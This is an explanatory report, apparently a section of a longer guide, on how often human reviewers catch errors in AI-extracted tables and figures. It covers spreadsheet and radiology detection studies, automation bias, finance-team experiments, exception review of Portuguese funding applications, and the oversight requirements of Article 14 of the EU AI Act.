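With either method, a new person found almost 20 percentage points more of the errors than the person who had made them. The best arrangement left about 42 of the 358 errors in the data, and the worst left about 215. Typing the data again took 29% longer than reading it aloud. The true detection rates may be a little lower, since an error that every check missed wouldn't be among the 358.

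The participants all compared data with a source, value by value, as someone checking an AI extraction would. But a form has a fixed place for each answer, so the checker rarely has to work out which row, year or unit a number belongs to. The experiments therefore mostly measure how well people find character errors, which are probably easier to find than structural misreadings.

Double entry catches a structural misreading only if the second person starts from the question rather than from the model's answer. If the model took the 2024 figure for licence fees in 2025, a person who looks up "licence fees, 2025" in the income statement and types what they find will notice the error. They will miss it if they only find the model's number on the page and retype it.

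### Looking for errors in spreadsheets and reports

In other experiments, people search a finished document for anything that looks wrong. This task is less like checking an extraction, because people often have no source to compare the document with, but researchers have measured it more often.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students look for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three and found 83%, but each group found only errors that at least one member had already found alone, and one group dropped a correct finding.

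The three reviewers' combined lists left out 17% of the errors. If each reviewer had missed 37% independently of the others, all three would have missed the same error only about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), so people, like models, tend to miss the same errors.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. For comparison, proofreaders find 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of complex ones, while a single person inspecting software code finds 20% to 40% of errors.

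The average hides large differences between kinds of error. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, reproduce results from a thesis by Warren Anderson. In it, 65 people with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found 37% overall. Anderson also ran 11 checking programs on the same spreadsheet and scored how well they flagged each error. Six of the errors show the range:

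| Planted error | People who found it | Average score of the programs |
|---|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| A formula covers the wrong range of cells | 57% | 9% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| The data contains a typing error | 32% | 0% |
| A number is stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A lookup function is wrong | 6% | 9% |

Most participants missed both the typing error and the wrong cell, the two errors most relevant to table extraction. Fewer than 60% of participants found any given error in the test.

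Planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 mistakes that other students had made while building a two-year income forecast. Each inspector got one spreadsheet and wasn't told whether it had errors. Together the inspectors found 56% of the mistakes, about the same share as in experiments with planted errors.

Participants found 69% of the slips in which someone had the right plan but typed it wrongly, and 48% of the mistakes in which the plan was wrong. A structural misreading is more like the second kind, because the model accurately copies a number from the wrong place in the table, and nothing in the cell shows that the number is wrong.

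People find real errors in medical documents at somewhat higher rates. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave eight people 200 radiology reports from a hospital in Wenzhou. Half of the reports contained a total of 120 errors that radiologists had made in their daily work.

| Readers (two in each group) | All errors | Missing content | Wrong location | False-positive rate |
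|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 75% | 93% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 72% | 88% | 1% |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 59% | 88% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 20% | 48% | 17% |

Radiologists found about nine in ten of the wrong-location errors, which resemble the swapped left and right eyes in the eye-test reports. However, the readers worked from the text alone, and the researchers had left out every report whose error could only be confirmed by looking at the scan again. A knowledgeable reader could notice the remaining errors from the report itself. A reader couldn't notice a creatinine value under the wrong date this way, because nothing in the extracted table contradicts it.

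The test set also came from reports that someone at the hospital had already corrected, so mistakes too inconspicuous for anyone to notice were less likely to be included. Both choices probably make the readers look better than they would in routine checking.

### Reviewers who see a wrong answer first

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice measure how much it matters that a reviewer sees the AI's answer first.

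*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the clearest of these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

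| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help from right ones. Still, very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Rating a mammogram takes judgment, whereas someone checking a table can look up the answer, so wrong values in a table should be easier to reject if the checker does look them up.

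*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic study. Correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Wrong advice lowered accuracy well below what people achieved without AI. According to the same review, people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to verify. A figure in a table is hard to verify, for example, when the line giving its units is three pages away.

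In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased, and having the model reason at greater length didn't restore it.

Such studies still don't closely resemble daily practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models use written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. A busy doctor might check less than a volunteer with a written case, or might know the patient and notice an error immediately.

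Human review can also be effective. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes medical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are the percentages of notes with at least one such error, reviewers corrected almost nine in ten of the faulty notes. The result is probably so much better than for spreadsheets because garbled speech recognition often produces sentences that make no sense.

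### Why careful people miss errors

The best-supported explanation for why people miss errors is that the errors look plausible. Panko's 2016 review draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people often answer an easier question than the one in front of them without noticing. Someone checking a table can more easily confirm that a number is on the page than that it belongs to the right row, year and unit. A checker who confirms only that the number is there will feel just as sure.

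Omissions are also hard to find. The two non-physicians found only 20% of the omissions in the radiology reports, compared with 48% of the wrong locations, and one of them found just 2 of 32 omissions. Radiologists did far better because they know what a report should contain. *For the record* warns that omissions in AI-written notes may be particularly difficult to spot.

The evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare is less direct. Laboratory studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, have found this effect, but none of the checking experiments varied how common the errors were. Only one in 290 of the fields that the registry's operators checked contained an error, and they still found 88.3% of the errors with the best method, so people can catch most errors even when errors are rare. However, scrolling through thousands of correct values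 puts people under very little stress, and Panko's review includes older estimates that people make about twice as many errors in that condition as under moderate stress.

Detection also depends on speed. Aurigemma and Panko note that a person can inspect only 100 to 200 lines of software code per hour before the detection rate falls rapidly. At 150 values an hour, checking 10,000 values would take 67 hours. Most extracted figures need less thought than a line of code, and the Japanese operators spent no more than about two and a half seconds per field. At that pace, checking 10,000 values would take about seven hours. But two and a half seconds is barely enough time to compare two numbers, and too little to follow a column up through two levels of headings.

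More experience doesn't necessarily help people find more errors. Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than others but found no more errors. In Wenzhou, senior radiologists did no better than junior ones. Knowing the subject did make a large difference, since non-physicians scored much worse, so a company shouldn't have its accounts checked by someone who can't read them. But replacing a competent reviewer with a more senior one may not catch many more errors.

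People also overestimate how well they check. The students in Panko's 1999 experiment were overconfident when they worked alone. Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they caught and have no experience of the ones they missed. A reviewer who has just corrected 20 figures therefore tends to feel that the table is now correct.

### What a detection rate means for 10,000 values

Suppose two models each extract 10,000 values, and a person checks all of them at ten seconds per value. The rates are illustrative. The first detection rate is the average from the spreadsheet experiments, and the second assumes that the reviewer pays less attention when there are fewer errors to find.

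| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 120 | 20 |
| Errors left | 80 | 30 |
| Checking time per error caught | 14 minutes | 83 minutes |

In this example, the reviewer's drop in attention doesn't cancel out the gain from a better model. Even without review, the better model would leave 50 errors, against 80 for the weaker model after review. But reviewing the better model's output achieves much less for the same time, because the reviewer spends 28 hours in both cases and catches 20 errors instead of 120.

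Reviewers can also introduce errors, as the students did when they changed a correct entry to match a wrong one. If the reviewer wrongly changes just 0.2% of the correct values, that adds about 20 errors. The weaker model's data would then contain 100 errors, half as many as before the check, while the better model's data would contain 50, the same number as before.

Whether 30 or 80 errors in 10,000 values are acceptable depends on how people use the data. If errors are spread at random, an analysis that uses 100 of the values has a 26% chance of including at least one wrong value when there are 30 errors in 10,000, and a 55% chance when there are 80.

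An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some, a technique that software engineers have used since the 1970s. Suppose a manager secretly changes 50 values in a finished extraction. The reviewer finds 30 of them, or 60%, along with 90 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as hard to find as planted ones, those 90 are also about 60% of the total, so the data had about 150 genuine errors and about 60 remain.

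This method is weak because it assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Aurigemma and Panko describe evidence from software that people tend to plant simple errors, and that the method works for errors that are easy to find but not for difficult ones. For table extraction, the manager should change digits, swap years, shift rows and delete values, and calculate the detection rate for each kind of error separately. The manager also needs a list of the planted errors so that they can be removed afterwards.

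### Highlights, explanations and flags

Software can help reviewers check each value faster, for instance by linking it to its source cell, or it can point out the values that most need checking. Either kind of help can also lead reviewers to trust the output more without finding more errors.

*HoT* (2025), short for *Highlighted Chain of Thought*, tests a method in which the model highlights the facts in the question that it relies on and the places in its answer where it uses them. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten model answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with or without highlights. Highlights made the students faster and helped them recognise correct answers. But when the model was wrong, highlights tended to make students believe it was right.

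A link to a source cell could make a wrong figure look confirmed, as a genuine quote can. Highlighting the row label, the year and the unit line as well as the cell would show the checker what to compare, but none of these experiments tested that design. The eye-surgery study gave its clinician a supporting passage with each answer, but it can't separate the effect of the passages from that of a second look.

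Mehrotra and colleagues, whose software rebuilds tables from pasted text, asked 21 people to compare its tables with those from a simpler method. Participants rated the software's tables as more accurate, by 5.0 to 4.3, and preferred them for ease of checking and correcting in more than 60% of cases. These ratings don't show whether people catch more errors with the software's tables, which the researchers would have had to plant errors to learn.

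According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing doctors the reasons for an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any number, including a wrong one.

Flags direct the reviewer to suspicious values, but their usefulness depends on the program that raises them. Aurigemma and Panko tried two spreadsheet checkers on the students' 97 natural errors, and five people judged whether each program had usefully flagged each error. Of the 970 judgments, 5 were positive. The programs check for oddities such as inconsistent formulas, but most of the students' mistakes looked regular. Another team used such tools on 50 real business spreadsheets and reported that the tools found most of the errors, though its inspectors may have missed many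 errors that the tools can't detect.

Language models can flag more kinds of error, but false alarms become a problem when real errors are rare. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three versions of a checking system on 1,000 ordinary radiology reports. The simplest version flagged 191 reports, of which 12 contained a real error. The best version, which rechecked each suspected error before reporting it, flagged 88 reports, of which 14 contained a real error.

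A reviewer went from 15 false alarms per real error to about five. This is a large improvement, but someone who rejects five flags for every one they accept may start to reject them all. The researchers built a screen on which a reviewer accepts or rejects each flag with one click. This saves time but makes careless decisions easy. They didn't check the unflagged reports, so the number of errors that all three versions missed is unknown. A reviewer who sees only the flags also misses whatever the model misses, such as the swapped rows and columns in the test by Stewart-Evans and colleagues.

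Confidence scores work like flags if the reviewer checks only the least certain values. None of these studies measures how such scores affect detection, but the benefit depends on how many of the errors have low confidence scores. The weaker model makes 200 errors in 10,000 values. Suppose a reviewer checks the 1,000 values with the lowest confidence and catches 80% of the errors among them. If those values contain 140 of the errors, 88 errors remain, almost as few as after a full check, with a tenth of the checking. If the model gave high confidence to values it took from the wrong column, and only 40 of the errors are among the values checked, 168 remain.

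Double entry has by far the best results of these aids but is also the slowest. The equivalent for AI output is independent double extraction, in which the model makes the first entry and a person makes the second.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

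Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The experiments suggest that being aware of the risk isn't enough to catch errors. Panko argues that people can't make themselves error-free by trying harder, and that only checking methods with proven results should count as safeguards. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require tests with planted errors. Explanations and highlights meant to help overseers interpret the output might lead them to accept more wrong values than before, and a provider could only discover this by testing with known errors.

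For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. It has no such rule for financial or medical data.

Many of the uses in the earlier examples fall outside Article 14 altogether:

| Use of AI | High-risk under the 2024 Act? |
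|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect financial fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Yes |
| Medical devices that need certification by an outside body | Yes, if the AI is the device or a safety component of it |
| Reading annual reports or fund workbooks for an investor | Not on the list |
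| Extracting results from published trials | Not on the list |

Data extraction can also be one step in a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. For example, a bank's software might read an applicant's income from a payslip before a second program calculates the credit score. A scale error in the income figure would distort the score just as much as a fault in the scoring program. The bank might still argue that the extraction is only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which the Act exempts unless the system profiles people.

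For laboratory reports, the answer depends largely on whether the software counts as a medical device. Software that interprets results to guide a patient's treatment may count as one, but software that only stores or transfers results usually doesn't.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A bank or hospital should check the current amended text to see which date applies to its system.

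## Finance teams that check AI output

Many participants in the checking experiments were students, who faced little consequence if they missed an error. Finance staff might do better because they know their accounts and have to answer for mistakes. The most direct test so far is an experiment with managers who regularly review documents in their jobs.

### Managers who caught four errors in ten

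In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budgets, and human resources managers got job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to three groups. They told the first that an AI tool had drafted the documents, the second that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and the third that a person called Alex had. The documents were the same in all three groups.

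Managers in the AI-tool group found 41% of the errors on average, and about 30% of their flags pointed to something that was correct. The other two groups did about equally well, so on average it made no difference whether managers thought a person or an AI had written the draft.

The 41% combines budgets and job descriptions, so it isn't a detection rate for financial figures alone. The task was also closer to proofreading a draft than to checking extracted data against its source, and four minutes per document is not much time.

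The researchers then asked whether the managers wanted someone else to review the documents too. When asking carried no penalty, almost everyone said yes. In a second version, managers who asked for a second review gained tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had found more. In the AI-tool group, 46% asked. Only 58% of that group made the choice that fit their result, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a company leaves it to reviewers to request a second review, those who did badly will therefore often not ask.

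The label did seem to matter for one group of managers. About 23% of those surveyed worked for organisations that list AI agents on their organisational charts. These are the approximate results for them:

| | Told that an AI tool wrote the drafts | Told that an AI employee wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
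| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

These managers checked the work less well and more often passed it on to someone else. The comparison is shaky because each group had only about 60 managers, assuming their share was the same among those who finished, and the paper is a preliminary version. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

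Other accounting experiments measure how far people follow AI advice. In one described by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers responded to an auditor's view of what a patent was worth. At companies that use AI, managers moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system rather than a person. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on whether auditors accept AI-supported advice more readily after writing about their professional strengths. More reliance on AI is an improvement if the advice is right and a danger if it is wrong, so neither result shows whether people would catch a bad figure.

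### How accountants used confidence scores

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants' everyday work by surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. They partnered on the research with a company that makes AI-based accounting software.

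The software suggests which account a transaction belongs to, such as travel or equipment, and gives a confidence score. A wrong suggestion resembles a structural misreading, because the amount is right but ends up under the wrong heading. Suppose a company pays $12,000 to repair its delivery vans, and the software books the payment as new equipment. Companies spread the cost of equipment over several years, so this year's profit is overstated by up to $12,000. The books still balance, so a reconciliation check on the totals won't reveal the mistake.

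The confidence score is meant to show accountants when to look more closely. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions that the software had marked as uncertain. The researchers themselves are more cautious, and CFO Dive quotes them as saying that less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low". MIT Sloan reports that accountants in general still tended to follow the software when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction.

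In several of the checking experiments, experienced people found no more errors than others. Here, experience seems to affect whether a person questions the suggestion in the first place, and a low score is useful only if someone acts on it.

More experienced accountants also chose different tasks for the AI. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the study at length, reports that one standard deviation more experience went with 6% more use of AI for sorting transactions and 3% less for accruals, which require more judgment. Accruals are amounts a company records before any money changes hands.

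The accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. They also spread transactions over 12% more accounts, which Choi and Xie treat as a sign of better reporting because the records are more detailed. But neither detail nor speed measures accuracy, because booking a van repair to the wrong account can add detail, and a team can close the books sooner by checking less.

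The accountants also chose whether to use AI, so the more efficient ones may have been more willing to try it. To address this, Choi and Xie planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, registered as *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024). In an early pilot, according to the blog post, people randomly assigned AI help sorted transactions faster and more accurately than people without it. This suggests AI can improve overall accuracy even if the person using it misses some of its errors.

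### Exception review of 80,000 funding applications

A Portuguese government programme that refunds part of the cost of energy-efficient home improvements, such as new windows and solar panels, is a large-scale example of exception review. It received about 80,000 applications, with an average of 11 documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each application. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes the system that Marques, Duarte and colleagues built to help the reviewers.

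GPT-4o extracts details such as the buyer's name and the amount from the invoices and certificates. The software then compares these with what the applicant typed into the form. If they match, it marks the item "No Verification Needed". If one gives €1,254 and the other €1,323, it marks the item "Manual Check", and a reviewer looks at the documents. About 10% of the documents were in formats the software couldn't handle, and it flagged those for reviewers to check by hand.

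To test the system, the researchers graded about 7,000 checks from 200 applications, or 35 per application. On average, 76% of the checks needed no manual validation, which would leave a person about eight to validate per application. The researchers rated 88% of the outputs as accurate.

The 76% includes some wrong outputs because Marques and colleagues counted a check as needing no manual review if it was either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. Such an error is harmless only if a reviewer looks at it.

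By that definition, the share that needed no review should have been at least 88%. The figure may have been lower because the software often correctly flagged discrepancies that a person still had to resolve. Averaging across sections of the checklist could also have lowered it.

### What happens to an error that nobody flags

In this system, the applicant has already entered many of the values separately, which provides a safeguard that most table extraction lacks. If the model misreads an invoice for €1,000 as €1,600, the result won't match the form, and a reviewer will check it. The model's own mistakes therefore mostly cause false alarms, which take time to check but don't lose money.

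An error can still get through if the applicant and the model make the same mistake. Suppose a scheme covers only the price before tax, and an invoice shows €1,000 plus €230 in tax. The applicant enters the total, €1,230, and the model also extracts the total. Because the two figures match, the software marks the item as needing no verification, and the state pays too much.

Some items also have no second value to compare against. For example, the software can check whether an invoice is recent enough to qualify using only the date it has read. If it reads a delivery date as the invoice date, an ineligible claim may pass without a flag.

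Marques and colleagues say that missed errors were rare in their test, but even a low rate would produce many in a programme of this size. At 35 checks per application, 80,000 applications involve 2.8 million checks, so one missed error in every 1,000 checks would mean 2,800 missed errors. To estimate the actual number, someone has to check a random sample of the items that the software didn't flag.

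Appeals reveal only some of the missed errors, because applicants have no reason to appeal a mistake that benefits them. After the system came into use, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Reviewers may have made fewer mistakes, as the researchers infer, but appeals would also fall if more errors went in the applicants' favour, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

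Although three quarters of the checks needed no manual work, the system raised reviewers' productivity by only about 20%. Reviewers still had other tasks, and some lost confidence in the tool after it made minor errors or raised false alarms. Experienced reviewers who liked it estimated that it saved them up to 40% of their time.

The same team built a second system, which drafts summaries of companies' applications for funding to expand abroad. Summaries that reviewers wrote without AI had an average similarity of 0.77 to the AI's versions, on a scale where 1 means identical. When reviewers worked with the tool, the average was 0.99, though this figure comes from only 11 applications. Such a high score suggests that reviewers mostly kept the AI's text, although Marques and colleagues present it as better agreement. Reviewers may have kept the text because the drafts were good or because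 they had stopped questioning them.

An organisation without a second set of values to compare against can use confidence scores to decide which values people check. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit system that stores a score with each value it extracts, so auditors can set their own threshold for exceptions.

### What the 2026 surveys add

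Datarails, which sells finance software, commissioned a survey of 270 chief financial officers and other finance leaders. The survey took place in July 2026 and covered companies with at least 1,000 employees and $100 million in annual revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List*.

ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports that finance teams spend 26% of their working week checking AI output, based on managers' estimates rather than records of working hours. Only 5% of respondents would give the board an AI-produced financial report that no person had reviewed. These answers suggest that review is common in large companies, but time spent checking is weak evidence of how many errors people find.

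Macabacus, which sells software for checking financial models and documents, surveyed its own users about errors. According to Under30CEO, 62% of respondents thought at least one AI error had reached a client or senior colleague in the past year, and 46% suspected one had slipped into finished work unnoticed.

The 62% is the share of respondents who remembered at least one mistake, not an error rate. Someone who remembers one mistake in 1,000 documents counts the same as someone who saw mistakes every week. Respondents also reported what they believed, and they couldn't report errors that nobody had discovered. Macabacus (2026) says the report draws on a survey of its 75,000 users, which may be the number it invited rather than the number who replied.

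Only 23% had all four safeguards that Macabacus asked about: a named reviewer, a list of approved tools, a fact check and a check that the document fits the company's brand. A firm that verifies every figure but has no brand check would not count, so the share that checks its numbers properly could be much higher.

Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports another survey, in which 26% of respondents said AI errors had reached the board or an external audience. The gap between 26% and 62% could come from how the questions were worded or who was surveyed, so neither figure is a good guide to how often errors get past review.

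### Why misread tables seldom become public cases

Some of the best-known AI errors at large accounting firms involve invented references. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* describes how Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after admitting that some footnotes and references were wrong. AB magazine adds that Deloitte Canada had a similar incident a month later, and that EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 because AI had invented up to 60% of its references. In all three cases, the reported problem was a report's references, not a misread table or an error in company accounts.

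When an AI model takes a figure from the wrong column, a reviewer who searches the source for that figure will find it, so the error is harder to catch than an invented reference. If someone does find the mistake later, it looks like one a tired analyst might make. A company that corrects its published accounts has to explain which figures were wrong, but it may call the cause a clerical error without knowing that a model was involved.

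Staff may not have told anyone that they used AI, in which case an investigator would find a wrong number in a spreadsheet but no record of how it got there. Accounting Today's *Humans* cites a study by the accounting firm EisnerAmper in which 22.4% of professionals said they get permission before using AI, while 21.7% said they don't bother. Wood, a professor at Brigham Young University, expects most mistakes to come from this kind of unofficial use.

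Companies also disclose little about the incidents they know of. *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, by the technology company HCLTech, calls their statements about AI risk generic and says they fail to capture real incidents. It proposes sorting incidents into five types, including operational failures and errors in decision support. A misread table could fall under either, so someone searching for table errors in a register sorted this way might not find it.

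Some wrong decisions never lead to an investigation. If a model merges the figures for two private equity funds and an investor turns the manager down because of the resulting average, the investor has no loss to trace. The manager may never learn why, and neither of them has a reason to open the workbook again.
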